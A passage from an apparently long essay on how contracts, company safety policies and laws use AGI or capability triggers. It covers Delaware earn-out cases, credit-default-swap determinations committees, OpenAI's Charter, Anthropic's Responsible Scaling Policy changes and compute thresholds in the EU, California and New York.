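The contract's governing law also matters. A survey that Laster cites in *Penton* found that 24 US states distinguish experts from arbitrators and 22 do not. The federal appeals courts are divided. The same AGI panel's interpretation of the definition might therefore be final in one state but not in another. The law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz advises companies to state whether the decider is an expert or an arbitrator, which terms it may interpret and what remedies it may grant (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision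 Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator* (2026)). Otherwise they may have to argue the same dispute before both a court and an accountant.

### The committees behind credit default swaps

Financial markets already have standing committees that decide whether a trigger has occurred. A credit default swap pays its buyer if a company or government defaults on its debts or, under many contracts, restructures them. Since 2009, regional Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided whether such a "credit event" has happened, and their decisions apply to standard contracts across the market.

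A full committee has traditionally had 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in the swaps and five from investment firms. A decision needs 80 percent of the votes, or 12 of the 15, so the banks can't decide alone. If neither answer gets that many, three outside reviewers decide. When more than 60 percent of the committee has backed one answer, the reviewers can reject it only if they are unanimous. Otherwise, two of the three reviewers can decide.

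The committees work from public information and can't make a borrower disclose its financial records. Public information is usually enough, because a missed payment or a forced debt exchange is hard to hide. On March 1, 2012, the European committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring was not yet a credit event. Eight days later, after Greece had used new legal powers to impose the exchange on investors who had rejected it, the committee ruled that a credit event had occurred. A committee limited to public information would do much worse with AGI, since the best evidence might concern a model that only its developer had seen.

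This system has built-in conflicts of interest, because members may vote even if their firms hold the swaps in question. The firms must have written policies for managing these conflicts, and the committees publish how each member voted. Large dealers also have a reason to vote fairly, because they trade swaps on many borrowers, sometimes buying protection and sometimes selling it, and need other investors to trust the committee's future decisions. But a fair vote can't prevent investors from engineering defaults to collect on their swaps, as some have done.

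An AGI committee of AI companies would have the same conflicts of interest with less of this restraint. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in a single decision, and other developers might vote with their own contracts in mind. The 80 percent rule and the outside reviewers would be worth copying, but the members should not come from AI companies.

### Who could sit on an AGI panel

An AGI panel would need people who understand AI, can examine unreleased models and have no stake in the outcome. AI companies have recently started letting such people in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights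 to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These evaluators would be better placed than a credit committee to judge an unreleased model, and more independent than the employees Microsoft could place at OpenAI. But the restrictions would cause problems in a contract dispute. If OpenAI redacted the test results behind a finding of AGI, Microsoft could not check them. If the payments ended only when the panel published its finding, each month of delay would be worth $500 million to Microsoft, assuming a revenue share of $6 billion a year.

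The evaluators have only part of the expertise needed. METR mainly measures how well AI does software and research tasks, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Neither shows how well AI does the work of nurses, accountants or electricians. A panel applying OpenAI's definition would also need labor economists and people from those occupations, and perhaps a lawyer to keep it within its authority.

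Independence could also be difficult to secure. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. METR also works with OpenAI, so it might worry about losing access to both companies if it made an unwelcome ruling in a dispute involving one of them. Courts may not treat such ties as disqualifying. In the *Stillfront* case, the buyer's law firm had discussed hiring the arbitrator's accounting firm for another matter soon after the arbitration began. Nobody told the sellers, but Traynor upheld the award because the contact did not strongly suggest bias.

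Embedded evaluators would probably be better at providing evidence than at ruling on whether AGI has arrived. They could run the tests the contract names and report the scores confidentially to both companies, while arbitrators decided what the definition meant and whether the scores met it. METR could then do work it already knows how to do without having to decide who gets billions of dollars.

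## How parties can hasten, delay or fake a trigger

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and must pay a partner 20 percent of it until AGI arrives. That percentage is about what OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft. The partner receives $10 billion a year, so moving the date of AGI by one month is worth about $830 million to one company or the other. Either could spend a great deal on tests, lawyers and product changes to gain a few weeks.

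The developer in this example gains from an early date and the partner from a late one. An investor that has promised money if AGI arrives, as Amazon may have done, usually gains from a late date too, because it never has to pay if AGI has not arrived by the long-stop date. But a developer may prefer to wait if AGI would bring new regulation or make it lose a partner's computing power. People outside the contract, such as a trader who has bet on the year AGI arrives, can also have an interest in the date.

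### Ways to move the date

A developer that wants an early date can train its model on tasks that resemble the agreed test, which may raise the score much more than it improves the model's other work. It can also keep trying. If a model that isn't quite good enough has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests ten such models on separate sets of tasks, the chance that at least one of them passes is:

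1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The partner might see only the passing score. A developer that wants to delay the trigger can test with a small budget or not test at all.

The choice of evaluator can affect the result because evaluators may use different tests, and tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give very different scores. If the two companies each appoint a member of an expert panel, each will look for candidates who have already published a view of AGI that suits its interests.

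If the trigger depends on models that customers can buy, a developer can also delay it by keeping its strongest model for its own staff and selling a weaker one.

A developer could avoid meeting the 2019 definition, which referred to "a highly autonomous system", by splitting its system in two. In the invented economy described earlier, one system outperformed people at work accounting for 53 percent of wages, including 18 percentage points from software and analysis. If the developer moved those skills into a separate product, the two products would cover 18 and 35 percent. Neither would meet the definition, but a customer who bought both could do everything the original system did.

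Related companies can use a similar maneuver to stay below a profit trigger. Suppose the threshold is $100 billion and a developer makes $110 billion in profit. If it pays a sister company $20 billion to license patents, it reports a profit of $90 billion, but the group as a whole loses no money.

Most of these steps can have an innocent explanation. Companies sell specialized products, move patents between subsidiaries for tax reasons and hold back models they consider unsafe. In court, the other side would often have to prove the developer's motive.

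### The "Five Levels" paper

A dispute over an unpublished OpenAI paper suggests that a trigger can affect research as well as products. In July 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had a five-level scale for AI progress, whose top level was AI that could do the work of a whole organization. Fortune (2024) raised the question of which level counted as AGI.

In June 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had prepared but not released a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". The paper divided AI progress into stages instead of giving a single definition of AGI. Some of WIRED's sources said OpenAI withheld it partly because of the contract with Microsoft. OpenAI denied this and described the levels as an early attempt at terminology.

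The public evidence doesn't settle who was right, but the motive is easy to understand. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its models near the bottom, Microsoft could have quoted it to dispute a later declaration of AGI. A paper that put them near the top might have helped OpenAI in court but alarmed Microsoft during negotiations. The AGI clause gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to read the paper before publication, when it would otherwise have been an ordinary contribution to a debate about terminology.

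### When the buyer controls the milestone

Courts have dealt with similar incentives in earn-outs, which are parts of a purchase price that the buyer pays later, and only if the business reaches an agreed milestone. The buyer runs the business after the sale, so it has a lot of control over whether it must pay. An AI developer has the same kind of control over a trigger based on its own models.

The seller's protection depends mainly on what the buyer promised. In *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. Qinetiq North America Operations LLC* (Strine, 2015), the buyer of a cybersecurity company paid $40 million up front and promised an earn-out of up to another $40 million if revenue was high enough. The buyer agreed not to divert or postpone revenue with the intent of reducing the earn-out. Revenue fell short, and the seller argued that the buyer had made decisions it knew would reduce the earn-out.

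Strine ruled that the buyer broke its promise only if it had acted at least partly to avoid the earn-out. Knowledge alone wasn't enough, and the seller hadn't proved that motive. The seller had asked during negotiations for broader promises, such as adequate funding and reasonable efforts to hire staff, but the buyer had rejected them all.

Under a clause like that, an AI developer that would have to pay its partner when it reached AGI could move its best researchers to a shopping app, knowing that this would delay AGI by a year. If it moved them because the app was profitable, the partner would probably lose a lawsuit over the delay.

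### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robots

Auris Health negotiated much stronger protection when it sold itself to Johnson & Johnson in 2019. The price was $3.4 billion up front and up to $2.35 billion for ten milestones. Eight required clearances from the FDA for Auris's two robots, iPlatform and Monarch, and the other two required sales targets. LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in the resulting dispute, describes two promises that protected the regulatory milestones:

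- Johnson & Johnson would use "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract defined as its usual practice for its own "priority" medical devices.
- It would take no action in order to avoid an earn-out payment, and would not take the cost of the payments into account in its decisions.

Within days of the sale, Johnson & Johnson set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a robot it was already developing. Eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both machines. More than 80 Auris employees stopped their planned work to patch up an early prototype for the contest. iPlatform won, but Johnson & Johnson then merged the two projects, although an internal forecast showed this would add a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figures improved "when you consider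 what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

In 2020 Johnson & Johnson wrote the value of the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It stopped rewarding employees for reaching them, dropped iPlatform by the end of 2021, and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

Fortis, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued and won in 2024. The trial judge compared iPlatform with Velys, Johnson & Johnson's only comparable priority device, which had faced no such contest or merger. On appeal, Johnson & Johnson pointed out that the contract let it consider ten factors, including safety, competition and profitability. LeGrow held that these factors let the company choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but did not let it undermine them to serve other business goals.

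The ruling would help a partner whose developer deliberately neglected its most capable model. But a developer that had promised to make efforts toward AGI could be held liable for slowing down because it thought the model was dangerous. The contract could list safety as a valid reason for delay, as the Auris contract did, though a developer might then use safety as an excuse.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

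The law firm Quinn Emanuel distinguishes two kinds of efforts clause. An inward-facing clause, like Auris's, compares the buyer's efforts with how it treats its own products. An outward-facing clause compares them with what similar companies would do.

The drug company Cephalon agreed to an outward-facing clause when it bought Ception Therapeutics in 2010. It paid $250 million up front and promised up to $400 million more if regulators approved Ception's antibody, with half tied to approval for asthma and half to approval for an inflammatory disease of the esophagus. Cephalon had "complete discretion" over the business but had to make the efforts that a company with similar resources would make (Glasscock, 2024, *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*).

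The asthma treatment succeeded, and the shareholders received $200 million. The esophagus treatment had missed one of its main goals in a trial before the sale, because patients on a placebo also said they felt better. Cephalon proposed several ways around this problem, but the FDA rejected them, and Cephalon gave up on the treatment in November 2011. The shareholders argued that Cephalon had to continue unless doing so would be unreasonable, while Cephalon thought it only had to act in good faith.

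According to Gibson Dunn (2024), another law firm, Glasscock asked whether a reasonable company in the same circumstances would have continued. He found no breach, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Traynor, 2025).

The sellers of Syntimmune did better against Alexion, which bought their company in 2018. Alexion agreed to pay $400 million up front and $800 million for eight milestones in the development of an antibody. It denied that it had reached the first milestone, a successful early trial, which required a payment of $130 million, but the judge, Morgan Zurn, decided that it had.

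Zurn also found that Alexion had not made commercially reasonable efforts to reach the later milestones. Goodwin (2025) reports that Alexion ended the program in December 2021, after cutting its internal estimates of the drug's chance of success for two diseases from 30 and 34 percent to 10 percent each. AstraZeneca, which had agreed to buy Alexion a year earlier, attributed the decision to safety concerns and poor commercial prospects. The court awarded another $181 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca takes $181M hit in Syntimmune shareholder lawsuit*.

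| Case | Paid up front | Depended on milestones | What the buyer promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lazard* | $40 million | $40 million | Not to divert or defer revenue in order to reduce the earn-out | Buyer owed nothing |
| *Himawan* | $250 million | $400 million | The efforts of a company with similar resources | Buyer paid $200 million for asthma and owed nothing more |
| *Alexion* | $400 million | $800 million | Commercially reasonable efforts | $130 million for the first milestone and about $181 million for later ones |
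| *Johnson & Johnson* | $3.4 billion | $2.35 billion | The efforts it gives its own priority devices | Final judgment of about $811 million |

Neither kind of efforts clause fits an AI developer very well. A company that puts nearly everything into one line of models has no other priority product to compare them with. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they disagree about how fast to go. A judge might find that one careful developer would have delayed a model for six months and that another would have released it at once.

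### Putting a price on a missed milestone

The trial judge in the Johnson & Johnson case multiplied each missed iPlatform milestone by the chance of reaching it, using the parties' own estimates from the time of the merger. They had put the chance at 75 percent for the first milestone, worth $400 million, and 80 percent for the other five, worth $150 million each:

0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $900 million

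The Supreme Court later removed the first $300 million, for reasons explained below. Fortis's law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), reports a final judgment of about $811 million, which it calls the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history. The judgment also covered a fraud claim and presumably interest. The court in the Alexion case also weighted payments by probability and discounted them for time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Calculating Earnout Damages*, 2025).

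This method compensates the seller but may not discourage the buyer. A buyer with an 80 percent chance of reaching a $150 million milestone pays an average of $120 million if it tries honestly. If it sabotages the milestone, it pays $120 million only if the seller finds out, sues and wins. With a 60 percent chance of that, sabotage costs an average of $72 million. Interest, legal fees and a damaged reputation reduce the advantage, but might not remove it when billions of dollars are at stake.

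AGI would also make the probabilities much harder to estimate. Suppose two companies thought in 2019 that AGI had a 5 percent chance of arriving before their contract ended. If a judge used that estimate to weight damages for a lost $10 billion payment, the award would be only $500 million, even if the sabotage happened when AGI was nearly finished. The judge might use later estimates instead, but the developer would have produced most of them.

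The court can also take a long time to decide. Alexion's $130 million payment was due in October 2022. In August 2026, the court was still deciding how to calculate the interest, after Alexion won about $12 million on a counterclaim over defective drug supplies (Zurn, 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*).

### Good faith

A partner whose contract has no efforts clause could rely on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, the duty that limits a board's freedom to declare AGI. LeGrow explains that Delaware judges use the covenant mainly to stop a party from abusing discretion the contract gives it and to fill gaps left by events nobody could have anticipated.

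In an older case, *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, the contract let an underwriter cancel a deal if, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made the deal inadvisable. The court still required the underwriter to judge honestly and in good faith.

But the covenant can't override a right that the contract grants. In *Glaxo Group v. DRIT*, Glaxo had to pay royalties for as long as certain patents contained a valid claim. It gave up a key patent and stopped paying. The contract's definition of a valid claim excluded claims that Glaxo had disclaimed, so the court allowed this.

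These two cases could lead to different results for two similar AGI clauses. If payments end when the developer *determines* that AGI has arrived, *Blish* suggests the determination has to be honest. If they end when the developer *releases* a model with a certain score, the developer could argue, as Glaxo did, that the contract let it choose when to act. It might release an unfinished model just to stop paying.

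Filling gaps in a contract is even harder. Johnson & Johnson's milestones required "510(k)" clearance, the FDA's route for devices similar to ones already on sale. After the merger, the FDA said new surgical robots like iPlatform would first need "De Novo" review, its route for novel devices. The trial judge found that the change made little difference to the time or cost, and used the implied covenant to treat De Novo clearance as satisfying the first milestone. LeGrow reversed that ruling because the contract named only 510(k) clearance and the parties could have foreseen the change. The other awards survived because iPlatform could have used 510(k) clearance for later procedures once it had passed De Novo review.

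An AGI clause tied to one benchmark would carry the same risk. If the evaluator stopped publishing the benchmark, a Delaware court would probably not substitute a similar one, because AI tests go out of date so often that both companies should have expected this to happen. The company that wanted a later trigger would benefit without having done anything wrong.

### Blocking a condition and then relying on it

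The prevention doctrine is more useful against delay. If a party's wrongful conduct contributed materially to the failure of a condition, that party can't use the failure to escape a duty.

The best-known recent example is *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), in which a judge made the private equity firm Kohlberg buy a cake decoration company for $550 million despite Covid. The seller could force Kohlberg to complete the purchase only if Kohlberg's loans were available. They weren't, but the court found that Kohlberg had not made its promised "reasonable best efforts" to get them, according to Potter Anderson's *Snow Phipps Group v KCAKE Acquisition*. Cooley (2021) explains that Kohlberg could not use the lack of loans to avoid the purchase, because it had materially contributed to that lack.

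A similar argument could work if Microsoft refused to appoint its members of an AGI panel and then said that its duties continued because no panel had verified AGI. A judge could excuse the missing verification. But someone would still have to decide whether a working panel would have verified AGI, and that could leave the judge to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

The doctrine also applies only if a party acted wrongfully. If a contract doesn't require a developer to test its models, the developer's partner would struggle to show that not testing them was a breach.

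### The Hovnanian default

In 2018 GSO, the credit arm of Blackstone, tried to trigger a payout by arranging a default. It had bought credit default swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, defaulted. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing on the condition that the company skip an interest payment of about $1 million. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, which it owed to one of its own subsidiaries.

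The plan also increased the payout. A swap on $100 of debt pays roughly $100 minus the market price of the borrower's cheapest eligible bonds after a default. Hovnanian issued new bonds with a low interest rate and a distant repayment date, which investors would buy only at a large discount. If those bonds traded at $50, the swap would pay about $50, even though Hovnanian could still pay its debts.

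Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued, but a federal judge in New York refused to stop the deal. In April the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned that manufactured defaults might count as market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment on May 1. GSO and Solus then settled, and Hovnanian paid before its 30-day grace period ended, so the swaps were never triggered.

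In 2019 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which writes the standard contracts, revised them so that a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. This makes manufactured defaults less attractive, but it also makes the trigger less definite, because the committees that rule on defaults may now have to judge a company's finances. Before, they mainly had to check whether it had paid.

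A trader who had bet on an early AGI date could pay a developer to announce AGI or to submit a model trained specifically for the test. A contract could require evidence that the model had also improved at other work, but the parties would then argue about what counts as improvement.

### What the law is likely to miss

These doctrines are strongest against sabotage and lies. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the court also found fraud in the negotiations over a $100 million Monarch milestone. The company's chief executive presented the milestone as almost certain, although the company knew that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating. LeGrow explains that silence alone is not active concealment, but even a nod or a smile can be if it is meant to mislead. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable if it told its partner that AGI was years away while hiding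 a test result that suggested otherwise.

| Method | Best legal argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting or delaying a model | Efforts clause | The developer may have had good business or safety reasons |
| Lying about results | Fraud | The partner has to discover the lie |
| Splitting a system or moving profit | A promise not to act in order to avoid the trigger | Proving the motive |
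| Blocking the panel | Prevention doctrine | Someone still has to decide whether AGI had arrived |
| Training for the test | Good faith | The score is real, and the contract asked for a score |
| Reporting only favorable tests | A duty to disclose every result, if the contract has one | Without that duty, the developer may have broken no promise |

Motive is easier to prove when someone has written it down. In a case with more than 1.5 million documents, Fortis had the chief financial officer's message about the contingent payment. Executives who have read the decision will presumably be more careful about what they write.

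Selective testing is harder to challenge because every result the developer reports can be true. Suppose a developer hires respected evaluators to run ten sound tests, passes two and cites only those two when it declares AGI. It hasn't falsified a score, blocked anyone or neglected its model. If it never claims that these were the only tests, it may not have committed fraud either. Its partner could ask a judge to imply a duty to report the other eight results, but a Delaware court would probably refuse because the companies could have written that duty into the contract.

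## Company promises that depend on AGI

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. American courts normally enforce a promise only if it is part of a bargain, and nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for this one, so OpenAI could probably break it without owing compensation.

The main exception protects people who reasonably relied on a promise. Suppose a small laboratory shared its research plans with OpenAI because of the Charter, and OpenAI used them to overtake it. The laboratory could ask a court to enforce the promise or at least compensate it for its losses. But most people who would benefit from a safer race to AGI have never acted in reliance on the Charter.

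### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The promise covers any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

Success here means outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so the promise has all the gaps of that definition. It also depends on a forecast. Suppose OpenAI asks five experts for a rival's chance of success, and they answer 30, 40, 45, 60 and 90 percent. The average, 53 percent, meets the condition, but the median, 45 percent, doesn't. Waiting two years wouldn't show whether the condition had been met, because an event with a 53 percent chance often fails to happen.

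The forecast may also depend on what OpenAI does. A rival with a 45 percent chance of reaching AGI on its own might have a 60 percent chance with OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI put its own chance at 70 percent, it could argue that the rival wasn't going to reach AGI first.

OpenAI didn't say who would make the forecast or judge whether a rival is "value-aligned", so in practice OpenAI decides both. Even a rival that clearly qualified would have trouble enforcing the promise in court, because "assisting" could mean handing over chips and staff or just giving advice. OpenAI also left the specifics to be worked out later, and New York's highest court refused to enforce a similar agreement to renew a lease at a rent "to be agreed upon".

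Keeping the promise might even be illegal, since antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing not to compete. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

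In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise and the cap on its investors' returns as parts of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) then set out five principles for the company and omitted the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger them and makes no commitment to stop competing.

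Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a rival. That is probably right in practice, but Altman didn't formally withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI had agreed with California six months earlier to publish the Charter.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of promise, which depended on what its own models could do. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to having stronger safeguards ready if a model reached a dangerous level of capability, and to pausing if it couldn't get them ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

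One threshold resembled an economic definition of AGI, but covered only one job. A model would meet it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

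Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might not be able to put some of the safeguards in place alone.

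Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic simply broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would get the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible warning to the world.

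They still accept most of Anthropic's reasoning, because they agree that a company that pauses alone could fall behind less careful rivals. They also worry less than others about the lost commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and partly because the commitment had always been conditional. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The footnote makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of abandoning a firm promise, but it also supports the critics' broader complaint, because many people had believed in a pause that was always conditional.

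The replacement promises explicitly depend on rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a similarly strong argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match their safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about other companies' unreleased models to tell whether either promise applies.

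Anthropic and OpenAI both now want industry-wide rules. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI proposed shared safety standards on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did their work for $5 billion would apparently count. This test is much more definite than "most economically valuable work" because it specifies the jobs, the employer and the acceptable cost.

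The other way is for AI to improve twice as fast as it would have without much help from AI. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year. Together they produce a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without that automation, which is as hard to observe as economic growth without AI.

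On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 9, it published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told the investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The last two statements are consistent because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

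A forecast can give people time to prepare, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects them to make its research. Estimates of past acceleration were also open to dispute. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated from the unredacted report that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not, according to Zinner. If a contract had set the trigger at exactly two, payment could have depended on a difference of 0.03.

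Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, better testing and reports that outsiders review. Under the old policy, Williams and Freund explain, the consequences of reaching a threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Anthropic made its declaration less than nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. Its models had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the timing proves little, but companies probably find it easier to admit that they have met a threshold when the consequences are mild.

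### Who could take a company to court

The Charter and Anthropic's policy aren't contracts with the public, but several kinds of law can still give parts of them legal force.

| Kind of law | Who can sue | What they can sue for |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Mainly state attorneys general | A court order to serve the charity's purpose and protect its assets |
| Public benefit corporation law | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors' failure to balance profit with the public benefit |
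| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in some states, customers | Misleading claims about a product or its safety |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Misleading statements that matter to investors |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow a published framework |

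Charity law matters to OpenAI because a nonprofit controls its business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). California agreed not to object to the restructuring, so the memorandum, unlike the Charter, is an exchange of promises. A San Francisco court resolves disputes about it, and neither side can end it alone.

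Some of its terms are stronger than anything in the Charter. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the company's mission, not its profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California can enforce either term without proving that AGI has arrived.

The promise to help a rival has a weaker legal basis. OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as containing the principles the business "will use to execute the Mission." The attorney general could argue that OpenAI must follow those principles, but OpenAI could reply that it only agreed to publish them. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before approving a change to the mission of its business, but the memorandum doesn't require notice of a change to the Charter.

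OpenAI's mission gives a court few specific terms to enforce. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI cut the statement in 2024 to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's directors could claim in good faith that humanity would benefit most if OpenAI won the race to AGI. Musk's charitable trust claim failed because he sued too late, so no court has decided how far the mission limits the directors.

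Oversight also depends on who the directors are. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the memorandum's first year, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. That satisfies the memorandum, but it leaves most directors responsible for both the charity and a company that wants to sell shares.

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Judges usually accept a decision if the directors were well informed, had no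 conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve. An investor who sued to make Anthropic pause would probably lose, and few investors would want to sue.

Consumer and securities law punish deception, which is different from breaking a promise. If a company sincerely planned to pause and later changed its mind, its original statement wasn't necessarily false. Anthropic also calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments", which makes it harder to argue that it misled anyone. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies in October 2026 as part of an investigation into whether AI companies are putting consumers at risk. The demands are not findings that either company broke the law.

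Securities law may have more effect on what companies disclose. Zinner found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met its research threshold, only the statement in its filing for investors. Once the shares are on sale, buyers can sue if the final version of that filing contains a false statement that matters to investors. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. But they can recover only their financial losses, and a court wouldn't order Anthropic to slow its research.

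SB 53 comes closest to making safety promises enforceable. Large AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't follow it. But a $1 million penalty is small for such companies, since a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes.

Each company also chooses what to put in its framework. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy probably isn't enforceable in the same way. The law also prohibits some misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them, but the company could still change its plans. Even if a developer put a promise to pause in its compliance framework, it could later remove the promise by publishing the new version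 and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

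## Triggers in legislation and regulation

The main laws on advanced AI, in the European Union, California and New York, regulate developers according to the computing power used to train a model and, in the two states, the developer's revenue. None of them depends on whether anyone has built AGI. Computing power and revenue are much easier to check than whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work, but neither measures what an AI system can do.

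### Computing power and revenue

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the developer must also notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so.

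California's SB 53 (reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its threshold ten times higher and includes the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) copies both thresholds. New York originally defined its "large" developers by computing power, but the amendment switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

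| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Status | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | No test | In force | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the strictest duties | In force | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state agency |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the strictest duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 |

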